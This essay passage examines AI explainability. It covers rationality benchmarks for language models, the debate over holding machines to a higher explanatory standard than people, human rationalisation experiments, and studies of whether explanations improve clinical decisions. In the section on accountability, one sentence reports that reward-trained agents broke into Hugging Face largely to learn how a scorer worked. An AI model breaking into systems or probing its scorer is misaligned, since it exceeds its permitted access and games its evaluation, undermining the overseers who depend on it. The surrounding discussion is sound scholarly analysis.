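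In the strategic games, which included the beauty contest, people averaged 0.72 on a scale where 1 is fully rational. Of the models, both from 2023, that scored highest and lowest, Google's text-bison scored 0.78 and ChatGLM2-6B scored 0.36. Models seldom did better than people in any of the games. A player who chose 0 in the beauty contest because they believed language models reason very well would have overestimated most of these models.

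Zhou and colleagues conclude that the games were too complex for most of the models, but their scoring may also explain part of the gap. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The benchmark counts betrayal as the rational choice when the game is played once. In a similar game about contributing to a common fund, it counts keeping one's money as rational. A model inclined to cooperate would lose points in these games and gain them in the cooperation games, which is roughly the pattern in the results. This can't explain the low scores in the beauty contest, which doesn't involve a choice between cooperation and betrayal.

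The beauty contest benchmark gives a higher score for a number closer to 0, but 0 is the best choice only if the other players also choose very low numbers. Against a group whose average is 30, for example, a guess of 20 wins and a guess of 0 may well lose. A model that correctly predicted its opponents would choose higher numbers, and guessed accordingly, would be more rational in the outcome sense than one that gave the textbook answer of 0, but it would get a lower score.

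None of these tests examines how a model reached its answer. Zhou and colleagues distinguish theoretical rationality, which concerns beliefs, from practical rationality, which concerns decisions, but they measure both by the models' replies. They also warn that the training text may have included the same questions, in which case a high score could come from memory.

A small change to a question can sometimes separate these possibilities. In Kahneman's bat-and-ball problem, the two cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents. That answer could have appeared many times in a model's training data. If the total is changed to $1.30, a model that repeats the famous answer will give 5 cents, one that only subtracts $1 from the total, as most people are tempted to, will give 30 cents, and one that then halves the remainder will give the correct answer,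 15 cents. A run of correct answers to new versions would be good evidence that the model has a sound method for this kind of puzzle, though it would not show that the model has a good reason for refusing a loan.

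## Whether machines should be held to a higher standard of explanation than people

A human loan officer might not have given the refused applicant a trustworthy explanation either. If people explain their decisions no better than neural networks do, it seems inconsistent to demand more of the networks. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, made an influential case for this view. They worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill (2024), in *Against the double standard argument in AI ethics*, disagrees with them and sets out their argument like this:

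1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to think that opaque AI systems should be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to think that opaque AI systems should be more transparent.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. The first premise is a factual comparison, and psychologists have some evidence about the human half of it.

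### Experiments on how people explain themselves

In the 1970s, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. All four pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. They gave reasons such as the knit or the sheerness. None of them mentioned the position, and almost all denied that it had mattered when the researchers asked. (Lee repeats a version from Nassim Taleb's *The Black Swan* that has twelve pairs, but the original had four.)

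The stocking experiment, like those with planted hints, tested whether people's or models' stated reasons included a known cause. Language models acknowledged the hints fairly often in their chains of thought, whereas the shoppers never mentioned position. The comparison is a little unfair to the shoppers, because the hint was written in the model's prompt and nobody had pointed out the order of the stockings. The shoppers' reasons may also have been incomplete rather than false. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers probably compared the pairs one after another, and that position affected the choice only through these comparisons. A shopper who said the last pair looked sheerest may have reported her impression correctly without knowing why she had it.

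In 2005, an experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues weakened this defence. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only about a quarter of these swaps. When they missed one, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by citing a feature that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any.

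The most extreme cases of people wrongly explaining their own choices are patients whose surgeons cut the connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. Each half then sees only one side of the visual field, and usually only the left half can speak. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed the left half of one patient's brain a chicken's claw and the right half a snowy scene, then asked him to point to matching pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. The half that could speak had not seen the snow, but he immediately explained the shovel by saying that you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

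Buckner concludes from research of this kind that an unbiased assessment would rate people and deep neural networks about equally transparent. This goes beyond the evidence, because the experiments show that people can sincerely give a false explanation of their own behaviour, but not how often they do so when deciding on loans. The experiments involved trivial choices or very unusual circumstances, whereas a loan officer who checks a form against a minimum income probably knows why she rejected it. Establishing the first premise would require comparing how often human and machine explanations are right. Uwe Peters, a philosopher who thinks that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than automated ones, knew of no experiment that had compared the two.

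### Parole rulings before and after a meal

A study of Israeli parole boards suggests that hidden causes also affect serious decisions. Shai Danziger and colleagues (2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges, who took two meal breaks a day. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero just before the next break, then returned to about 65% after it. Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges fall back on refusal because it is easier. Lee adds that every judge could surely have given a plausible explanation that did not mention the time since the last break.

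Other researchers doubt that food or rest had so large an effect. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out that the cases did not come in random order. The boards tried to finish one prison's cases before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. These prisoners succeeded about 15% of the time, and those with a lawyer 35%. Legal representation can't explain the whole drop, because going from prisoners with lawyers to prisoners without them would lower the rate from 35% to 15%, not from 65% to almost nothing. Danziger and colleagues replied that the drop remained when they controlled for representation.

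Andreas Glöckner (2016) raised a statistical objection. Favourable rulings took about 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones. Suppose a judge has six minutes left before lunch and can tell roughly how long each case will take. She will hear a short case, which is probably a refusal, and leave the long one until afterwards. The last ruling before lunch will then usually be a refusal and the first one after it will often be an approval, even if lunch doesn't affect her judgment. Glöckner's simulations suggest that such planning could produce a good part of the drop.

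The study is only indirect evidence that judges rationalise, because Danziger and colleagues compared the judges' rulings, not the reasons they gave. It is better evidence that outsiders find it hard to work out what influenced a judge. Anyone with access to the loan network can submit the same form twice with one entry changed, but nobody can give a judge the same case before and after lunch and erase her memory in between. In this respect, a network is easier to investigate than a judge, even if no engineer can read it, and this supports the first premise better than the study does.

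### Asking machines only for everyday reasons

Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanations but object to demands that a system's inner workings be revealed. In 2018, for example, a committee of the House of Lords said that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks for some purposes. Zerilli and colleagues reply that no human official meets such a standard, and that it could keep neural networks out of the areas where they would do the most good.

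Zerilli and colleagues think a machine's decisions need only the kind of reasons people give one another. If Mary stays in on a Saturday night, it is enough to know that she had an expensive week and is saving for a house, and nobody wants a list of her brain states. This explains her behavior in terms of beliefs and desires, which is called taking the intentional stance. They propose equivalents for machines. A car insurer could tell a customer which factors raised or lowered her risk score, how similar drivers fared, or what happened to one driver like her. It could also tell her that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night.

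A customer does have little use for the weights, but the proposed equivalents of Mary's reason don't justify a decision as her reason does. Her wish to buy a house explains why she stayed in and also makes staying in sensible. A lender that tells an applicant she would have got the loan with smaller savings gives her a causal explanation but no justification. The insurer's list of factors also has all the problems of feature attribution.

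Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the moral reasons for wanting an explanation call for something difficult, if not impossible, to extract from an automated system. One legal response is to ask only for a justification. Internet Policy Review's *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* takes this approach, arguing that human motives are hidden too and that what matters is the quality of the justifying reasons. This works well when only one decision has good reasons behind it. In a close case, though, a competent writer can justify either verdict, and the losing side will want to know what decided it.

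### Explanations from a system's design

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, give two arguments for holding machines to a higher standard. The first is that everyday reasons can leave out the most important part of an explanation. In 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed and killed 189 people. A faulty sensor had indicated that the plane's nose was too high, so an automatic system pushed it down. In everyday terms, the system "believed" that the plane was pointing too far up and acted on that belief. But investigators needed to know that engineers had designed the system to rely on a single sensor.

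Günther and Kasirzadeh recognise that human behaviour sometimes calls for this kind of explanation too. If a neurological disorder makes a patient shout obscenities, we explain the shouting by the disorder, not by a desire to insult people. But neuroscientists can rarely explain an ordinary decision by the design of the brain, whereas engineers can often examine an algorithm and change it. People also bear more responsibility for the machines they build than for the behaviour of other people. Zerilli and colleagues accept that every decision-maker should be as transparent as is feasible without an unreasonable loss of accuracy or money, so the disagreement is partly about how much of either to give up.

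The example is less convincing for neural networks. Engineers wrote the rules of the aeroplane's system and could find the flaw by reading them. Programmers can't do this with a large network, although in a very small one they can identify a weight, such as the −1 in unit B, and correct it. The argument therefore supports a higher standard only where someone can meet it.

Their second argument concerns networks to which nobody can attribute everyday reasons. A network that recognises dogs might rely on some combination of pixel values such as:

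x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

This number might help to predict whether a picture contains a dog, but it doesn't correspond to any belief about dogs, such as that they have four legs. A post hoc method could still produce such a belief as an explanation, but nobody could check whether it was faithful. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that for such networks we have to rely on explanations of the design.

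But if the formula is the best available explanation, a rule entitling people to an explanation does not help those affected by the output. It seems more natural to conclude either that nobody should use such a network for decisions that require reasons, or that those who use one should have to show a tested record of accuracy instead. The problem is also smaller for loans than for photographs, because inputs such as income and savings have everyday meanings.

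### Whether people's hidden reasoning is safer

Hill challenges the second premise. He argues that even if AI systems are as transparent as people in every way, their opacity may be more dangerous. Human beings evolved slowly, in similar environments, so the hidden parts of their thinking are "stable, uniform, and safe". AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on very different data for very different goals. His most dramatic example is the worry, associated with Nick Bostrom, that an AI system might carry out its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips, which no human decision-maker would do. He also gives the example of discrimination, for readers who find the first one far-fetched. Zerilli and colleagues say that bias is not unique to machines, and Hill answers that bias in machines may take new forms and be hidden in new ways.

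One classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the photos. A person may also mistake a husky for a wolf, but probably because of its ears or coat. People's shared background also makes their short explanations useful. When a loan officer says that an applicant's income was too low, her colleagues can safely assume that she didn't also penalise the applicant for having some savings, but they can't assume that about a network.

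Some psychologists think this confidence in other people is misplaced. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported on a team that found people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. The team thinks people "delude" themselves that they understand human decisions, partly because they assume others decide the way they do. It concludes that holding inscrutable but more accurate algorithms to a higher standard may be impractical and perhaps bad for social welfare. The magazine rightly points out that someone has to show in each field that the algorithms are more accurate.

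If Hill is right, people are not entirely deluded when they project their own way of thinking onto others. They can't describe how a judge weighs a case, but because they resemble her, they may still have a good idea of what she would never do. Their own way of deciding is a much worse guide to what a network would never do.

Hill's argument works better if it describes human thinking as "familiar" rather than "safe", given people's record of wars and persecution. Banks and courts have had centuries to learn about bribery, favouritism and prejudice, and have imperfect rules against all three, but they have had little time to learn how networks go wrong.

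This is a good reason to demand more evidence before using a network, but the evidence doesn't have to be an explanation. A lender could find the applicants whom the loan network penalises for saving by running it on a fine grid of incomes and savings, without understanding either unit. No one can do this for a language model that accepts any text, so examining its internal parts would be more useful. Hill denies that he is applying a double standard, because he also would not entrust decisions to a new kind of human being whose hidden thinking was as varied and changeable as that of AI systems.

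### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

Peters rejects the claim that people and machines are equally opaque, because a stated reason affects what a person does next. Suppose a recruiter turns down a candidate and says the candidate lacked experience. If she then hires somebody with less experience, her colleagues will criticise her, so she has a motive to stick to the reason she gave. Even if that reason began as a rationalisation, it may become a real cause of her later decisions.

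Some follow-ups to the photograph experiment support this. When people chose again between the same two faces, they tended to pick the one they had been tricked into defending. In another study, researchers gave people false feedback about their answers to political questions. Many accepted the altered answers as their own, and the change in attitude remained a week later, especially among those who had argued for it.

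A separate program that explains a network, such as LIME, has no such influence on the network. Peters imagines a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. The explaining program cites a prisoner's age, but the system relied on ethnicity, which is correlated with age in the records. The system will keep using ethnicity, however often the program cites age, until an engineer notices and corrects it.

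The difference is real, but it gives fairly limited support to human explanations. It helps future candidates, not the one who has just been rejected. The people in the political study became consistent, but only with an opinion the experimenters had given them. Others seldom accuse people of inconsistency, and Peters also infers from this that people usually keep to their stated reasons. But an accuser has to see several decisions side by side, and a rejected candidate normally sees only one.

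A lender could also make commitments on behalf of its network. For example, it could promise that nobody with an income above 0.75 will be refused a loan because of modest savings, test the network against that promise, and override any refusal that breaks it. The contrast is already less sharp for language models, because a model's earlier text is part of its input. A reason it has given can influence its later answers in the same conversation, though usually not in a conversation about the next applicant.

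Peters also thinks that people trust reasons partly because they expect a person who gives reasons to live up to them. If so, a machine that gives reasons in the same style may receive trust it has not earned. But he doesn't conclude that opaque systems are useless. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), he disagrees with the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, who holds that scientists cannot take appropriate responsibility for the workings of opaque AI systems. Peters thinks she overlooks how similar human and AI opacity are in science.

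### Scale and accountability

Zerilli and colleagues think the standard of explanation should depend on what is at stake, not on whether the decision-maker is a person or a machine. One network may decide millions of cases, which seems a good reason to be stricter with it than with a loan officer, but they reply that some people have as much influence. A supreme court's ruling binds a whole country, and a head of government can send an army to war.

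Supreme courts hear both sides, publish long reasons and print the dissenting opinions. If a network used by every branch of a bank has a comparable reach, then by this reply's reasoning the bank should meet a standard closer to a court's than to that of the loan officers the network replaced. The network's errors are also harder for applicants to avoid. An applicant rejected by an officer who dislikes modest savers can try another branch, but if all the branches use the same network, she will get the same answer everywhere.

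Zerilli and colleagues also consider accountability. People who make bad decisions may lose their jobs or go to prison, and machines cannot. They reply that people need such threats because their motives can make them behave badly, whereas nobody can give a machine an incentive to do so. This was a reasonable claim in 2019 about a program that scores forms. It is less convincing now that developers train agents by reward. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so largely to find out how a scorer worked, and they behaved much as if they had a bad incentive.

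The lender has motives even if its network has none. Müller thinks people currently want explainable AI to enable those who use a system to explain the decisions they base on it. He asks for "justification to an extent", not full transparency, and does not expect an AI system to explain its own reasoning. On this view, the applicant is asking the same thing of the lender whether an officer or a network assessed her form.

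A political version of this idea draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that public institutions should justify their decisions in terms that citizens could all reasonably accept. An organisation can owe people such a justification even if its employees rationalise all the time. *Explainability, public reason, and medical artificial intelligence* accepts the framework but defends the use of some medical systems that nobody can explain, at least where the risks are low. An official body can test such a system rigorously and use the results to justify the policy of using it, though not each output.

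### What decision-makers owe to the people affected

In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) look for the moral problem with opaque systems in how decision-makers treat people, not just in what they tell them. They argue that anyone who makes a decision about another person owes that person duties of consideration. Some of these duties are epistemic, concerning knowledge and belief, and others are practical. For a loan, we might take the epistemic duties to require care over what the lender believes about an applicant, and the practical duties to require care over how it acts on those beliefs. Automated decisions sometimes violate these duties, which Grant and colleagues consider a weighty reason against using opaque systems.

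On this reading, an explanation alone does not fulfill the duty. The lender can truthfully tell the applicant with modest savings why it refused her without having considered whether the reason is a good one. An officer who thought hard about her circumstances but never told her the conclusion would have given her consideration without an explanation.

The duty applies to people as well as machines. A tired judge who refuses parole without properly reading the file also violates it. But opaque systems create an extra difficulty. A lender that doesn't know what a score depends on can't tell whether it is giving weight to things that should have none, even if it wants to treat applicants well.

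Careful consideration by a person is a weighty reason to prefer human loan officers, but a network's greater accuracy can outweigh it. Suppose that out of every 1,000 creditworthy applicants, human officers wrongly refuse 80 and a network wrongly refuses 50, including 5 whom it penalises for modest savings. With the network, 30 more people get their loans, and it would be hard to argue that they would have been better off with an officer who considered them carefully but wrongly refused them.

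*Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) would object to leaving some decisions to AI even if it always agreed with human experts. Susienka argues that someone who is sentenced to life in prison, or whose insurer refuses to pay for life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what it means for her life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. She argues that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should decide together which ones. She also thinks that people who hand over such decisions weaken their own capacity for moral judgment.

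No explanation, however faithful, could satisfy this demand. But a human decision may not satisfy it either, since the Israeli judges spent only about six minutes on each case. In *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, Przegalinska similarly complains that a paper on AI in organisations compares AI with an idealised picture of human judgment. A right to a human decision is worth most when the human has the time and authority to disagree with the machine.

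AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes how one AI system could recommend the result that best matches past cases, another could write the reasons, and an overworked official could do nothing but sign. The law professor Adam Samaha has defended some rubber-stamping as a way to reach good enough decisions without using too many resources. The article raises the possibility that officials have a duty to think which they cannot delegate. If so, the official in this example has failed in that duty even if the written reasons are excellent.

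In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) come closer to the original double standard argument. They say that supporters of a right to explanation demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for others in similar areas of science and social policy, without good reason. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

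The applicant with modest savings could easily be one of these cases, because a lender that looks only at overall repayment might never notice her. An audit with test forms would also catch the mistake, so she doesn't strictly need a right to an explanation as long as somebody runs the audit. But if nobody does, the lender can't know how rare such cases are.

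## Whether explanations improve high-stakes decisions

Besides fairness to the applicant, one reason for wanting explanations is that many people expect a doctor, loan officer or judge to make fewer mistakes with a program's recommendation after seeing what led to it. Researchers can test this by giving some people a recommendation alone and others the same recommendation with an explanation, then comparing how often each group gets the answer right.

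People need different things from an explanation depending on their role. A doctor needs to notice when a recommendation is wrong for her patient. A loan officer who already suspects a mistake needs reasons her manager will accept for overruling the program. A defendant can't overrule his score, but he can object if he learns that it counted someone else's conviction. Most of the experiments study the doctor's problem of noticing a wrong recommendation.

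### When the program is no better than the person

By 2020, several studies had reported that people made better decisions when a program explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that, in the studies they compared, the program alone had done better than the people it was helping. In one study of loan defaults, people with the program's help scored 0.682 on a scale where 0 is the performance of people alone and 1 is that of the program alone. They would have done better to accept every recommendation, so anything that made them agree with the program more often would have looked like an improvement.

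Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the network were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 completed each version of each task. Some participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, a task on which the network was right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 logic questions from law school admission tests, on which it was right 65% of the time. Everyone who had help from the network saw its recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Some also saw an explanation, which for many of the reviews was LIME's highlighting of the words that had contributed most.

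On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. With the recommendation and the percentage, they reached 89%, better than either people or the network alone. With the highlighted words as well, they reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the tasks.

They did make people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not it was right. Some arithmetic shows how this can leave the total unchanged:

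accuracy = a × c + (1 − a) × w

Suppose a program is right in 84% of cases, and an explanation raises the accuracy of people's final answers from 95% to 97% in those cases but lowers it from 55% to 45% in the others. Overall accuracy goes from 88.6% to 88.7%, although people now miss more of the program's mistakes. These figures are invented, but Bansal and colleagues saw this pattern on the beer reviews and the law questions. On the book reviews, where most people could spot the network's mistakes without help, explaining its answer improved accuracy even when the answer was wrong.

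The confidence percentage was also a strong baseline, because people could already use it to tell where the network was more likely to be wrong. The network made 8 mistakes on each set of 50 reviews, and 7 of them were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident.

For the law questions, no program could produce a reasonable explanation, so one of the researchers wrote an argument for each possible answer, including the wrong ones. These arguments justified the answers but had nothing to do with how the network had chosen. Unsurprisingly, people were more likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a decent argument.

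Judging beer reviews is not a high-stakes decision, and the participants had no special training. But they had an advantage over most doctors because they learned after every answer whether they were right.

### Heatmaps from a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. They did two cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model, and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

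Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The models changed this by the following number of percentage points:

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 lost points. The margin of error runs from 2.7 points of further harm to 7.2 points of benefit, so the experiment does not prove that heatmaps are useless. But even a 7.2-point benefit would leave about a third of the loss.

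An explanation can be faithful and still not help the person who receives it. The heatmaps failed even though, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they plainly marked irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of older patients. Jabbour thinks a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. The students in the husky experiment only had to recognise snow, but a clinician has to connect a bright patch on the spine to bone density, connect bone density to age, and then realise that the model is using age instead of signs of disease, all while trying to make a diagnosis.

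### Trust without better decisions

Explanations do better when researchers ask people's opinions of them than when they measure people's decisions. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated one kind of heatmap highly for clarity and trust. It also describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a heatmap added. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. It rose to 88.5% with the heatmap, but this second increase was not statistically significant.

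Explanations that contain no information can also raise trust. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a 2019 experiment in which such explanations produced about as much reported trust as real ones.

More trust is an improvement only if people trust the right recommendations more than the wrong ones, and some experiments can't test whether they do. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all the diagnostic advice in this pilot study was correct. When advice is always correct, anything that makes people agree with it more often will make them more accurate. The paper acknowledges that agreement with incorrect advice is a separate issue.

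### Radiologists and a language model

Language models can write out an argument for a diagnosis, which should be easier to check than a bright patch on an image. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

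Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only the diagnosis. Those who saw the list of five scored only 2.5 points higher than those who worked alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

In Spitzer and colleagues' study, seeing GPT-4's reasoning doesn't seem to have made radiologists any better at rejecting its wrong diagnoses. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who had seen its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Those who had seen the diagnosis without the reasoning did so 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the short text that came with it was correct. These figures cast doubt on the study's conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors.

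Some of the benefit may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right about 16 of the 20 patients when it reasoned step by step and about 15 when it gave only a diagnosis, and one extra correct answer in 20 could account for several of the 7.2 points. Two analyses meant to rule this out gave different results. The step-by-step version still had an advantage in the analysis that adjusted for whether the model was right. It had no significant advantage in the analysis limited to patients on whom all the versions were right or all were wrong, but that limit also excluded many of the cases where the model's help mattered most.

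A worse problem with GPT-4's list of five diagnoses was that when the first was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases. Doctors consider several diagnoses to avoid fixing on one too early, but a list that looks like a colleague's careful work may give the impression that someone has already weighed the alternatives.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

All these experiments test whether an explanation helps someone with the case in front of them. An explanation may be more useful before anyone uses the model, and the best-known example is a neural network that was never used on patients.

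*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. The project's most accurate models were neural networks. A less accurate program, which produced readable rules from the same records, learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

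Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but they thought it was probably true that pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that it more than offset the danger. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma probably notice trouble with their breathing sooner and get to a doctor faster.

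Suppose that 11% of other pneumonia patients die. Of those with asthma, 5% die in intensive care, but 20% would die at home. Then:

- what the records contain: P(death, given asthma and intensive care) = 5%
- what the hospital needs to know: P(death, given asthma and being sent home) = 20%

A model trained on the records would correctly predict that patients with asthma are less than half as likely to die as the others. A hospital that sent them home because of this prediction would quadruple their risk. The network would still have scored well on new patients from the same hospitals, because those with asthma had also gone to intensive care, so this test would not have exposed the danger.

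The researchers found the asthma rule in another model, not by explaining the network, and inferred that the network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct the network's handling of asthma but worried about what else it might have learned. If pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, for instance, the network might recommend sending them home too. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, which scores a patient by adding up weighted details. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but people could see the weight for asthma and change it.

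The same prediction could be good for another purpose. Caruana points out that an insurer estimating how many patients will die under normal care should count asthma as lowering the risk. The error comes from using the prediction to decide who gets the care that lowered that risk.

### Models that people can read

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a model designed to be readable. It has this form:

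log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve for one input, such as age, and shows how much each value adds to or subtracts from the risk. Each fᵢⱼ is a heatmap for a pair of inputs that matter jointly. Training finds the shapes, and a doctor can look at every one. The pneumonia model had 46 curves and 10 heatmaps. (The loan network has only two inputs, so a single heatmap would display all of it, including the triangle where extra savings lower the score.)

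The asthma pattern was easy to see, and so were two others that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably for the same reason. The heart-rate curve was flat from 40 to 120 beats per minute because whoever compiled the records had entered every normal heart rate as 0, which left no data in that range.

A doctor can delete the asthma curve or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. This is better than removing asthma from the records before training, since other entries, such as wheezing, could then stand in for it. But she has to use her own judgment about how high to draw the new curve, because the records contain few untreated patients with asthma. She also has to know which patterns are suspicious. The predicted risk jumps at about age 86, and Caruana and colleagues can't say whether that reflects how doctors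 treat the very old or is an accident of the data.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) thinks people should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. In a passage quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, she argues that a completely faithful explanation of a model would be equal to the model, so nobody would need the original. This is a good argument against presenting a simple copy as a substitute for the whole network, but not against a true statement about one output.

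Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that uses a secret formula to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Rudin and her colleagues found three rules that were about as accurate as COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can apply the rules by hand and see whether a mistake in his record changed the prediction. He can also see that the first rule counts his age and sex against him, but being able to read the rule doesn't justify it. Both methods are right only about two-thirds of the time, and their accuracy may be similar partly because such records contain little that any model could use.

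Researchers disagree about whether readable models are less accurate in general. Rudin says that they are usually as accurate when the data are a table of meaningful entries. Caruana and colleagues describe a frequent trade-off between accuracy and readability, but their results are closer to her view. They measured accuracy by the AUC, which for the pneumonia data is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

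| Model | Readable | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Curves only | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Curves and heatmaps | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forests | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The table doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana says the readable model, made of curves and heatmaps, did as well on pneumonia as the best networks from the 1990s. On another set of pneumonia records from that time, a network had scored 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77. Some of the accuracy apparently lost by using a readable model was evidently lost because logistic regression was a weak one.

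Even readable models become harder to read as they grow. The hospital readmission model had 4,456 terms, and Caruana and colleagues showed only the six that contributed most for each of three patients. A doctor can check any term but won't check them all. The case for Rudin's policy is strongest for loans, bail and hospital admission, where the inputs are a manageable list of facts and someone can spend weeks on the model before it affects anybody.

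### Testing instead of explaining

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors don't need to understand how a system works if careful tests show that it works. Doctors have often managed without such understanding. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma took a similar position in 2021. As Hatherley and colleagues describe that position, knowing how reliable a system is can help a doctor justify accepting or overriding its output, even if nobody can explain the output.

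The pneumonia network is the obvious objection to London's view, since its test results were excellent. London can fairly reply that each system should be used only for the task it has been validated for. Aspirin trials measured what happened to people who took the drug. An equivalent trial of the network would have used its score to decide who went home, but the researchers had tested only whether it could predict deaths under the usual care.

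Such a trial would have found the problem, but patients would have been harmed in the process. With the invented rates above, four of the first 20 patients with asthma sent home would die, instead of one. Reading the rule revealed the problem without harming anyone. The people designing a trial also can't anticipate every small group of patients, and if only a handful of pregnant women took part, it might be hard to conclude much about them from the results.

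Lenders and courts also struggle to check their decisions, because refusing a loan or jailing a defendant prevents them from seeing what would have happened otherwise. An applicant who is refused never gets the chance to repay, so the lender can't tell from its records that it was wrong about her. Similarly, a defendant in jail can't show that he would have stayed out of trouble. A lender could learn more by approving a small random sample of the people its network rejects and tracking whether they repay, but a court could hardly release a random sample of defendants it considers dangerous.

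Validation alone is therefore most convincing where the outcome becomes known regardless of what anyone decides. A hospital that forecasts how many beds it will need next week will soon learn the actual number, and it can drop a network that forecasts badly without knowing why it did. The insurer's prediction of deaths is similar.

### Limited uses for post hoc explanations

Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations in medicine, while accepting that these explanations only approximate what the network does. They say that a simplified account can still be useful, as idealised models are in science. They also say that doctors who can predict how the output will change with the input have some understanding of the system.

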